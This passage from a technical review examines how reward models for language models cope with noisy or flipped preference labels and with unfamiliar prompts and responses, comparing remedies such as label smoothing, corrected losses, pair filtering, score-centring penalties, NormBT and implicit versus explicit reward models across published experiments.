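where the gap is the difference in true reward and a larger ω means a less certain labeler. With ω at 2, the labeler is right 92% of the time when the gap is 5, but only 62% of the time when it is 1.

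People's preferences can also differ. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a label favouring the long answer is not a mistake. A single label per pair is not enough to tell whether the labeller made an error, found the choice hard or held a minority preference. A method that reverses or discards unusual labels may therefore remove real disagreement along with errors.

Measured agreement varies widely. Besides the 72.6% among InstructGPT's labelers, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each would match a fixed preference about 75% of the time. In the paper's own comparisons of responses from its trained policies, human judges agreed with each other 93% of the time. Agreement evidently depends on the responses and instructions as well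 as on the people.

Papers on noisy preferences often put the share of wrong labels at 20% to 40%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated this share with Cleanlab, a program that flags probable labelling errors. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in SHP, another set of human preferences. The two high figures probably overstate the share of wrong labels. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples in Anthropic's data, nearly twice the number of comparisons, which suggests they gave each response its own label. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled.

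### What a perfect fit costs

If researchers flip 25% of the labels in a clean training set, a reward model that fits a flipped label orders that pair wrongly. A model that fits every label therefore scores 100% on the labels and 75% against the true preferences for the same pairs. A model that has learned the true preferences perfectly scores 75% on the labels and 100% against the true preferences.

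This arithmetic doesn't show how the model will score new pairs. The model may store the wrong labels as isolated exceptions, as in benign overfitting, or the labels may distort its scores for similar responses. Only testing the model on other pairs can distinguish these outcomes.

Errors in the test labels make any damage harder to see. If a share ε of them are randomly flipped, a model with true accuracy a has an expected score of

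ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

With 25% of the test labels flipped, true accuracies of 90% and 80% appear as 70% and 65%, which halves the difference between them.

Many researchers test reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) checked the benchmark's labels on 50 of the items that ten strong reward models most often got wrong. Three annotators judged each item, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain many of reward models' errors on the benchmark.

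### Shifted and replaced ratings

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted ratings instead of two-way labels. In their training data, HelpSteer2, people rated each pair of responses on seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (much better). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these ratings for five passes. The loss function uses learned thresholds to divide the difference between the two responses' scores into seven ranges, one for each level.

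The team corrupted ratings in two ways. A "shift" moved a rating one level up or down at random, and a "replacement" swapped it for any of the seven levels with equal probability. The table gives average benchmark scores, along with the share of preferences that replacement would be expected to reverse:

| Ratings corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, replaced | RM-Bench, replaced | Preferences reversed by replacement |
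|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.655 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.629 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.597 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.452 | 43% |

A shift is much milder than a flip. It can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can never reverse which response the person preferred. The score fell from 0.843 to 0.808 with 75% of ratings shifted, but it was 0.846 with every rating shifted, so variation between training runs is a more likely explanation for the drop than noise in the labels. On RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, the model trained with 75% of ratings shifted scored 0.655, practically the same as without corruption.

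Replacing half the ratings with random levels reverses about 21% of the preferences, because a random level favours the wrong response three times in seven. This lowered the RewardBench average by 8.6 points, to 0.757, so the model evidently still learned much of the true pattern. When every rating was replaced, it had nothing to learn and scored close to chance.

These models did not fit the corrupted ratings. Accuracy on the training set fell as the corruption increased, whereas a model that had memorised its ratings would have stayed near 100%. The loss function also prevents a very close fit, because Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the thresholds. Without it, scores and thresholds could grow together without limit, driving the loss towards zero if every rating had been fitted. The penalty keeps the thresholds finite, so each of the five middle levels covers a limited range of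 scores and its predicted probability can never reach 1.

### Flipped preference pairs

Experiments with two-way labels are closer to ordinary reward modelling. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels in three data sets and trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on them. The standard reward models had these accuracies, in percent:

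| Training data | Test | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held-out pairs | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Anthropic | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

The held-out pairs keep their original labels, which already contain natural errors, so RewardBench is the cleaner test. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained on Anthropic's data lost 2 points of accuracy there, while the one trained on Skywork lost 23. In both data sets, the flips cut the lead of correct labels over wrong ones to a fifth of its original size. But the Skywork model was far more accurate without flips, so it could lose more, and its smaller data set may have left fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

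In *PaTaRM* (2025), a standard reward model also fitted the noisy labels, and its peak accuracy declined steadily as the researchers flipped more of them. Accuracy fell to chance when they flipped 50%, because the labels then carry no information about which response is better. Peak accuracy leaves out any decline later in training, so it can overstate how well the model generalises once it has fitted the labels.

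In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how flipping preference labels affects the responses a reward model selects. A language model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's default response. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Anthropic's data, the selected response won 63.4% of the time with the original labels and 55.5% with 20% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, it won 43.9% of the time, so selection was apparently no better than taking the default.

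### Correct labels are learned first

Correct labels tend to share a pattern, so many of them push the network's weights in the same direction. A randomly flipped label doesn't fit that pattern, so the network can fit it only through details of that particular pair. *RIME* (2024), an earlier method for learning from noisy preferences, relied on this difference by treating the pairs with the lowest loss as correctly labelled.

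Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the assumption. With 40% of labels flipped, they took the 40% of training pairs on which the standard reward model had the highest loss. Flipped pairs made up 78% of this group, compared with the 40% expected in a random selection. Because the group was as large as the set of flipped pairs, it also contained 78% of all flipped pairs. The other 22% had lower losses, so the model had probably begun to fit some of them.

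*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found a similar pattern in Anthropic's original labels. The team trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged their margins. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average margin, which means that the models on average still scored the rejected response higher after training on those labels. GPT-4 also disagreed with most of these labels. Among validation pairs, it agreed with 16.4% of the labels in the group of 500 with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 95.6% of those in the group with the highest margins.

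The suspect labels apparently took an extra pass through the data to fit. In longer training runs, most of the standard model's predicted probabilities had moved close to 0 or 1 by about step 10,000, or roughly two passes. When the team flipped the most suspect 10% of labels before training, this took only about 5,000 steps.

A limited search found no reward model experiment that tracked accuracy separately on known clean and known flipped pairs until the model had fitted both. The order in which models learn the pairs is therefore better established than the damage done in the last stage of training. A high loss also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found pairs with fluctuating losses and near-random predictions, and people also found many of these pairs hard to judge. A correct label on a rare subject, of the kind Feldman argues a model should memorise, could also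 keep a high loss for a long time.

### Label smoothing and a corrected loss

Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with something lower. At a smoothing rate α, the loss on a pair is

−(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice. This has the same form as the expected loss on noisy labels. At a 10% smoothing rate, the best margin is therefore log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity, and the smoothed loss cannot fall below 0.325 nats, the noise floor for labels that are right 90% of the time.

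Smoothing limits the model's confidence but doesn't stop it from learning wrong labels. A model can give every pair a margin of 2.2 in favour of its label, including the flipped pairs. In the example with 25% flips, such a model agrees with 100% of the given labels and 75% of the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss that lets the model give up on a label it strongly contradicts. For an assumed noise rate η, it is

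−log((e^margin + a) / (e^margin + 1)), with a = η/(1 − η).

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes a pair's margin upward, assuming a 10% rate for both smoothing and the corrected loss:

| Current margin | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

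If a flipped pair has a margin of −5, smoothing pushes the model towards the wrong label at 90% of the usual strength, compared with about 5% for the corrected loss. If a pair has a margin of 5, only smoothing pushes the margin down.

The results fit this difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 0%, 20% and 40% flips on two data sets, average win rates were as follows:

| Base model | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
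|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 75.5% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 63.9% | 65.0% | 70.1% |

Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit from smoothing. It raised average accuracy across their tests from 67.8% to 69.9% with 20% of labels flipped, but lowered it from 62.8% to 61.9% with 40% flipped.

The corrected loss can still reach zero if the model fits every wrong label with a large margin. It therefore helps only if the model first learns the general pattern well enough to give those labels strongly negative margins before memorising them. Wang and colleagues assume that one response is always truly better. If people's preferences between two responses really split 70 to 30, an assumed noise rate of 30% or more treats the minority as mistaken and pushes the model towards certainty.

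### Flipping suspect labels and adaptive margins

Smoothing works better when developers know which labels to distrust. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* sorted Anthropic's training pairs into ten equal groups by their average margin across ten reward models, then trained a new model on each group. Models trained on the two groups with the lowest margins did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two groups made those pairs useful for training. Smoothing the labels in the lowest group also reduced the harm they caused.

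This method can strengthen errors that the ten models share. If they have all learned to favour long answers, they will give negative margins to many pairs in which people rightly preferred a short one. Flipping those labels would remove the examples that contradict the shortcut.

An adaptive margin changes how far apart the scores must be. In the form used for Llama 2, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−(margin − m))),

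where *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* sets m to the ten models' average margin for that pair. One pair of answers about how to study for a test had an average of −5.86, which suggested a wrong label. With m at −5.86, the loss is already down to 0.003 when the two scores are equal, so training has little reason to go on and favour the labelled response. In another pair, the labeler preferred a refusal to a response that gave out a singer's home address, and the average was 9.16. There the loss stays above 0.693 until the scores are more than 9.16 apart.

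Applying the adaptive margin to all the data improved validation performance, but this alone did not prevent overfitting, and accuracy still peaked and then declined. Combining the margin with flipped or smoothed labels gave steadier results.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), annotators labelled preference strength directly by indicating which of two preference pairs showed the stronger preference. The researchers then flipped these extra labels at random while training policies directly on the preferences. With half of the extra labels flipped, one version's test accuracy rose slightly, but its win rate fell. Noise can evidently reduce overfitting by one measure while removing information that the policy needs.

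Developers use similar methods at a much larger scale. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere trained its reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, and then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones. In the second stage, the most trusted labels had a target of 0.999 and ties had a target of 0.5. A target of 0.999 still permits a margin of 6.9 and a loss of about 0.008, so these soft labels hardly prevent a close fit. Cohere avoided a close fit in the first stage by training for a single pass, because it had found that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data.

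### Discarding suspect labels

Zhang and colleagues drop suspect pairs during training instead of changing their labels. They train two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on those pairs. The method keeps 80% of the pairs when 0% or 20% of labels are flipped, and 70% when 40% are flipped.

With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped, this method raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own training data reached only 67.6%, probably because it kept pairs that agreed with its existing errors. On Skywork, the method raised accuracy from 60.6% to 69.4%, still far below the 83.9% reached without added flips.

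Pan and colleagues address instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label varies from example to example. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest matching between two sets. One set contains the labelled examples and the other the model's predictions. The cost of matching example i to prediction j is

distance between the two texts + loss between label i and prediction j.

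SelectiveRM computes the distance from a language model's internal representation of each text. The penalty for matching a label is small if the label agrees with the reward model's predictions for similar texts, and large if it contradicts them. SelectiveRM has to match only a fraction of the examples, equal to one minus the estimated noise rate, so it can leave those with the largest penalties unmatched. Unmatched examples have no effect on the next update.

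In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of labels and tested on clean ones. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better):

| Data set | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain over ordinary training came from leaving examples out. A version that left examples out without comparing texts had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062, almost as low as the full method's. The full method also improved only slightly on earlier methods for noisy labels.

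The experiment did not really test the kind of noise that SelectiveRM addresses. The chance of a flip depended at most on whether the true label was positive or negative, not on how hard the example was. The labels also rated single responses as good or bad, so the model never compared two responses. Pan and colleagues trained only a small three-layer network on fixed representations from existing language models. Such a network has less capacity to memorise than a reward model trained end to end.

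*CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of clean labels to estimate how the error rate varies between examples, because noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate this. For preferences, somebody must still decide which labels count as clean when people disagree.

### Early stopping

If a reward model fits correct labels before wrong ones, stopping training early should leave many of the wrong ones unfitted. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the standard model's accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at about step 4,500, near the end of the first pass through the training data. Its accuracy on validation labels from GPT-4 fluctuated much more. The models trained with flipped or smoothed labels had stable accuracy on both sets of labels, so the exact stopping point mattered less for them.

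Developers can choose when to stop training even if their validation labels are noisy. If each label is flipped at random with probability ε < 1/2, a model with true accuracy a has an expected score of ε + (1 − 2ε)a, which peaks when true accuracy does. But the differences in score between checkpoints are smaller than the differences in true accuracy, so a small validation set may miss the peak by chance.

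Validation labels that share the training labels' biases are less reliable. The standard model scored higher than the denoised models on the original validation labels. The researchers attributed this to overfitting to noise, but memorising random errors in the training set cannot help a model predict unrelated errors in the validation set. The advantage must come from something the two sets of labels share, such as the labelers' habits or tastes. Whether a reward model should learn these is a separate question from whether it has memorised mistakes.

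### How close these models came to zero loss

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports the clearest case of near-zero training loss. When a reward model was trained on only the tenth of Anthropic's pairs with the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly approached zero while validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss higher and significantly improved performance. GPT-4 agreed with about 96% of the labels on the strongest validation pairs, so the training pairs probably had few wrong labels too. The paper attributes the overfitting to surface patterns that make such pairs easy to fit.

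The longer runs on all of Anthropic's pairs also came fairly close to zero loss, since most predicted probabilities ended near 0 or 1. The label errors in those runs occurred naturally, so nobody knew exactly which labels were wrong. The ten models used to find suspect labels were much further from zero loss. A quarter of the training pairs had negative average margins, so the models' average loss was at least 0.17 nats.

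When researchers deliberately flipped or replaced labels, reward models mostly fitted their labels less closely. Afsharrad and colleagues' models fitted their training ratings less well as corruption increased. In Zhang and colleagues' standard model, most flipped pairs still had high losses. Pan and colleagues stopped training once validation performance no longer improved. The standard model in *PaTaRM* did fit its noisy labels, but this does not establish that its loss was near zero. Wang and colleagues compared their reward models by win rate, which does not measure how closely each one fitted its labels.

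Therefore, none of these experiments tests how a reward model trained to near-zero loss on data with known flipped labels performs on clean new pairs. The drops in accuracy in the tables come from wrong labels and from fitting some of them. Fitting the rest could reduce accuracy further.

### Theory for policies trained directly on preferences

Im and Li's guarantee, which covers policies trained directly on preferences for a limited number of steps, holds as long as the rate of random flips satisfies

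ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N) ).

Here N is the number of examples, and γ measures how tightly they cluster around the two well-separated directions that the theory assumes. Below this limit, the share of new pairs that the policy orders wrongly is at most

c × e^(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in this second formula. More flips raise the number of examples needed, but once there are enough, the same bound on error applies.

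The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. By that measure, flipping 20% of labels requires about 2.8 times as many examples as clean labels, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as many. Im and Li prove nearly the same result for errors concentrated on uncertain examples.

To test the theory, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over sets of statements that express or reject a particular attitude, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. For one attitude, the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were about 18 units apart, and accuracy fell little until the flip rate was high. For another, they were only about 5 units apart, and accuracy soon began to fall almost in proportion to the flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely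 and tolerated more flipped labels, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated fewer.

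## Experiments on unseen prompts and unseen response sources

A reward model trained on perfectly consistent labels can still misjudge new responses if they differ from those in its training data. In the most direct test of this, reward models lost almost no accuracy on new prompts but several percentage points on responses from new language models.

### Four test sets

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. The paper replaces the dataset's labels with the choices of ArmoRM, an existing reward model that serves as the gold standard. ArmoRM scores the same response the same way every time, so these labels contain no random noise, and a reward model could in principle reach zero loss without memorising any mistakes.

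The researchers trained on two of the responses to each of 51,200 prompts, then tested the reward models on four sets:

- **Familiar:** the other two responses to each training prompt.
- **New prompts:** all four responses to prompts left out of training.
- **New response models:** responses to the training prompts from four language models outside the pool.
- **Both new:** responses from those four models to the prompts left out of training.

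For the familiar set, the paper reports accuracy. For the other three it reports Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has an accuracy of 0.850 on the familiar set and a tau of 0.705 on new prompts, which looks like a sharp drop. But if there are no ties, accuracy equals (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.705 means an accuracy of 85.3%. With every result converted to accuracy, in percent, the models trained with the ordinary preference loss compare as follows:

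| Base model | Familiar | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 81.3 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3B | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

New prompts barely changed the scores, but responses from new models lowered them by about 4 to 6 points. This fits the earlier finding that reward models partly learn which language models people prefer. But the new responses may also have been harder to rank, because they were probably closer in quality. The four new models had at most about 7 billion parameters, whereas the original pool ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4.

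Hong and colleagues define over-optimisation as accuracy rising on the training and familiar sets while stalling or falling on the other three. However, they report neither training accuracy nor how test accuracy changed during training, so the familiar set is the closest available substitute for training accuracy.

### From wide margins to extreme scores

Hong and colleagues trace the errors on unfamiliar responses to the way a reward model widens its margins. The final layer multiplies the hidden state, which is the network's internal state at the last token, by a vector of weights. The score is therefore

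length of weight vector × length of hidden state × cosine of the angle between them.

For a preference pair, the margin is

length of weight vector × distance between the two hidden states × cosine of the angle between the weight vector and their difference.

To lower the loss, training has to increase at least one of the three factors in the margin. The weight vector started with a length of about 1 and stayed within about 2% of that. The researchers attribute this to a small gradient. The gradient's size is the distance between the two hidden states multiplied by one minus the probability given to the label, and the hidden states are close together at first, while the probability approaches 1 later. The low learning rate is probably another reason. With Adam, 400 updates at a rate of 0.000003 would move each weight by about 0.001 at most, while a typical weight in a 2,048-entry vector of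 length 1 is about 0.02.

The margins therefore have to grow mainly through the hidden states. During training, the mean and spread of the distance between the two hidden states in a pair kept increasing, with a long tail of pairs very far apart. Hong and colleagues argue that the lengths of the hidden states also vary too much, which produces extreme scores and makes the model overconfident. On unfamiliar text, the lengths covered a different range than in training, so the scores were less reliable.

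Afsharrad and colleagues observed that, without their penalty on the rating thresholds, the scores of both preferred and rejected responses in the evaluation data diverged to extreme values.

The emphasis on length is less convincing. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Hong and colleagues' plot of hidden-state lengths runs only from about 90.75 to 92.75, a range of roughly 2%. Making a hidden state 2% longer without changing its direction changes the score by only 2%. Llama and Qwen models rescale the hidden state just before the final layer, which would explain why the lengths are so similar. Hidden states of equal length can still be far apart if they point in different directions. At a length of 92, a difference of only 5% of that length along the weight vector produces a margin of 4.6.

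A measurement on larger models also suggests that direction matters. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of hidden states occupies. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model had an effective rank of 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. For a model trained with Hong and colleagues' remedy, the corresponding values were 33.5 and 33.6. The ordinary model had apparently compressed its training data into fewer directions but did not compress unfamiliar text in the same way.

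### Keeping each batch centred on zero

The remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the preference loss:

λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

In the main experiments, λ was 0.001. Adding a constant to every score does not change the preference loss, so training can bring the average score to zero without changing any margin.

It is unclear how the penalty would prevent extreme scores, because scores of 10 and −10 average to zero and incur no penalty. However, the gradient given in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, which would instead follow from penalising the average squared score. That version would shrink both scores. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

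The penalty had small effects on the four test sets. When both the prompts and the response models were new, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points for Llama 1B, 1.1 for Llama 3B and 1.2 for Qwen 3B, but by less than 0.1 for Qwen 1.5B. The largest gain on the familiar set was 0.5 points, so the penalty helped more with unfamiliar responses.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork's 80,000 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style, and in its easy pairs the better response does. Accuracy, in percent, changed with the strength of the penalty:

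| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 5% on RM-Bench applies only to the hard pairs. Accuracy on easy pairs fell by almost as much, and overall accuracy did not change. The penalty seems to have made the reward model rely less on style. The model in the first row was Skywork's published reward model, so its training may have differed in other ways. Any such differences probably mattered little, because a model trained with a very weak penalty had almost the same scores.

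Hong and colleagues also used two of these reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy by reinforcement learning. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the responses and the win rate includes a correction for length:

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| With the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
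| With the penalised reward model (λ = 0.001) | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The reported 7% gain in win rate is relative to the ordinary reward model's result. It amounts to 0.61 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, and could easily be due to chance. The 40% reduction in length, measured against the policy before reinforcement learning, is much larger and is consistent with the weaker reliance on style.

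Other teams have since found little evidence that the penalty helps. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, applied it to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 80,000 pairs. The average RewardBench score was 72.23 with the penalty and 72.25 without it. This model may have been too small to benefit, since the benefit in Hong and colleagues' experiments grew with model size within each model family. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tried a similar penalty that draws the scores in each pair towards zero. They tested it on a reward model that judges responses about images as well as text, but left it out of their default recipe.

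### Which pairs move the model most

Xie and colleagues also connect hidden-state distance to generalisation, but through the size of each update. For the final layer, the size of a pair's gradient is exactly

(1 − probability given to the label) × distance between the two hidden states.

Suppose a reward model is equally wrong about two preference pairs, giving both labels the same probability. In the first pair, a refusal beats a harmful answer, and the hidden states of the two responses are 20 apart. In the second, correct code beats nearly identical code with one fatal error, and the distance is 5. Training on the first pair then changes the final layer four times as much as training on the second. Xie and colleagues found that gradients for the whole network also grew with distance among pairs with similar margins. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest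 average gradients.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by that pair's distance. They tested it with two base models and two data sets:

| Base model and training data | Average, ordinary | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
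| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The gains were largest where the two responses differ least, as the explanation predicts. They also suggest that a reward model with a low average loss can still fit some pairs much better than others. In ordinary training, the model may fit pairs with large surface differences long before it learns the small differences that determine whether an answer is correct.

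### Keeping the ability to generate text

An earlier remedy tried to preserve the hidden states that the reward model inherits from its language model. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, so the first updates may push the hidden states in unhelpful directions and damage what the language model had already learned. In 2024, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* addressed this by keeping the original output layer alongside the scoring layer. In its most reliable version, training minimises

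(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss,

where the text-generation loss falls as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. Both layers use the same hidden states, which therefore have to remain useful for writing text. The default α was only 0.01.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training and with a frozen network, in which only the scoring layer could change. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data sets, and tested them on held-out pairs from it and on two unfamiliar sets of comparisons:

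| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text generation | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen network | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text generation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
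| 400,000 | Frozen network | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text generation | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training was 3.9 points more accurate than the frozen network on familiar data but 3.7 points less accurate on HHH-Alignment. This is consistent with damage to the inherited hidden states, but HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so the deficit is only about eight comparisons. With more data, ordinary training outperformed the frozen network on all three tests. Adding text generation improved HHH-Alignment accuracy by 6.4 to 8.4 points at every data size, far more than Hong and colleagues later gained from centring the scores.

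The method also worked for larger models. With 40,000 pairs, it raised the RewardBench average of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 68.2 to 78.4. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a much larger data set reached 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base model and data.

Later papers have mostly explained why hidden states matter instead of retesting this method. Hong and colleagues cite the method but do not include it in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether centring the scores would improve it further. The most direct explanation of why inherited hidden states help comes from research on reward models that have no scoring layer.

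### Scores from a language model's own probabilities

A language model trained directly on preference pairs can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit score for a response is

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model).

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same preference loss.

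The paper proves that the two reward models can generalise very differently even when both fit the training data perfectly. The theorem assumes that hidden states stay fixed, responses are one token long, and both models are able to fit every training label. Suppose the training labels favour "Yes" over "No" and the test compares "Sure" with "Never". A language model's output layer has a separate row of weights for each token, so training an implicit reward model changes the rows for "Yes" and "No" but not the rows for "Sure" and "Never". The scores of the two new answers therefore stay tied, and accuracy remains at 50% however long training continues.

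An explicit reward model instead processes the whole response before scoring it. One update on a training pair changes the score of a new response by

learning rate × (1 − probability given to the label) × h_new · (h_preferred − h_other),

where each h is a hidden state and the dot measures how well two vectors align. If the hidden state for "Sure" is more like that for "Yes" than that for "No", its score rises. With enough training, the scoring layer approaches the largest-margin direction and correctly orders every new pair that this direction orders correctly. The training loss of both reward models approaches zero, but only the explicit one can use similarities in meaning between old and new answers. This also suggests why it helps to preserve the inherited hidden states, since they determine which new responses resemble the old ones.

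Razin and colleagues found an even larger difference in a simple experiment. They trained four language models, each as both an explicit and an implicit reward model, to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both kinds had perfect accuracy on these phrasings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models did worse than chance because raising the probability of one phrasing of agreement can lower the probability of other phrasings that would fit in the same place.

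The difference was smaller on ordinary preference data. Six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had the following average accuracies, in percent. The reworded tests used paraphrases and translations when the training data was UltraFeedback, and other mathematics problems when it was RewardMATH:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
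| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models usually did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, but did better on mathematics and code after training on general chat. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. Rewording also lowered the accuracy of explicit reward models, by almost nine points for those trained on UltraFeedback.

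The researchers also tested whether implicit reward models struggle because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, but could not write a single correct cycle, so they had evidently learned to judge answers without learning to write them.

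Im and Li had proved that implicit reward models can generalise to new prompts when the responses are the same as in training. Razin and colleagues' theorem shows that these models can fail to generalise when the responses are new. Hong and colleagues' explicit reward models also did worse on new responses than on new prompts, though their accuracy fell much less.

### Low loss or the way the model reaches it

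For clean labels, this evidence suggests that generalisation depends on how a reward model fits its training pairs, not on low loss itself. In Razin and colleagues' theorem, two kinds of reward model reach zero loss on the same data, but only one generalises. Because the theorem compares them at the same loss, it cannot show whether an explicit reward model would have done better on real data if training had stopped earlier.

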